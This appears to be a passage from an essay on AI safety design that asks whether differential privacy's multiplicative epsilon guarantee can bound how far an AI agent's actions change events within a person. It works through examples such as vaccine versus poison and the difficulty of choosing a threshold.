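Rounding alone can't satisfy any finite ε. If one extra person changes a count from "about 10" to "about 20", a result that was impossible without that person becomes certain with them. Rounding may still protect people reasonably well, but it sets no numerical limit on the risk. So the best-known use of a formal privacy threshold lasted for one census, and data users' need for accuracy influenced the threshold's value throughout.

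### What carries over to an agent's boundary

The most useful part of differential privacy to borrow is the form of its guarantee. A designer could require that an AI's act never change the probability of any internal event by more than a factor of e^ε compared with a default act, rather than limiting average infiltration. The AI must not be able to influence the default act, or it could move the baseline.

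This rule would forbid both kinds of intrusion that a count of bits misses. If nobody would otherwise have taken over an agent, an AI that does so once in a million steps raises the probability of a takeover from zero to a positive number, which no finite ε permits. An AI that intrudes every day when nobody else would have breaks the rule for the same reason.

Other parts of the method don't transfer. Differential privacy adds noise to a publication, which makes it somewhat less accurate but doesn't physically harm anyone. An AI that gives someone a sedative can't make that acceptable by randomizing the dose.

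The method also relies on one record hardly affecting a statistic about thousands of people, whereas a doctor's treatment is supposed to have a large effect on one patient. Suppose a vaccine raises a person's chance of having certain antibodies next month from 1% to 95%, and a poison raises their chance of being dead next month by the same amount. Each multiplies a probability by 95, so each needs an ε of at least 4.55, and any limit strict enough to forbid the poison also forbids the vaccine.

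Choosing the threshold would also be harder than it is in privacy, where everyone knows what they are trying to limit. A statistical agency can set ε by deciding how far an attacker's confidence may rise. If a 10% suspicion may rise to at most 20%, the odds may grow by a factor of 2.25, which gives an ε of 0.81. People can argue about whether 20% is too high because they understand what it means for somebody to find out their income or race.

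No accepted scale converts bits, or ε, into harm to an agent. The natural way to build one would be to set a separate limit for each kind of internal event. For example, the limits might allow an AI to raise someone's chance of a heart attack by at most one in a billion, but their chance of humming a tune by up to 30 percentage points. Such limits would give people a real guarantee. But whoever set them would have to decide which internal changes harm a person and how badly, and Lakin hoped boundaries would spare engineers from listing every harm.
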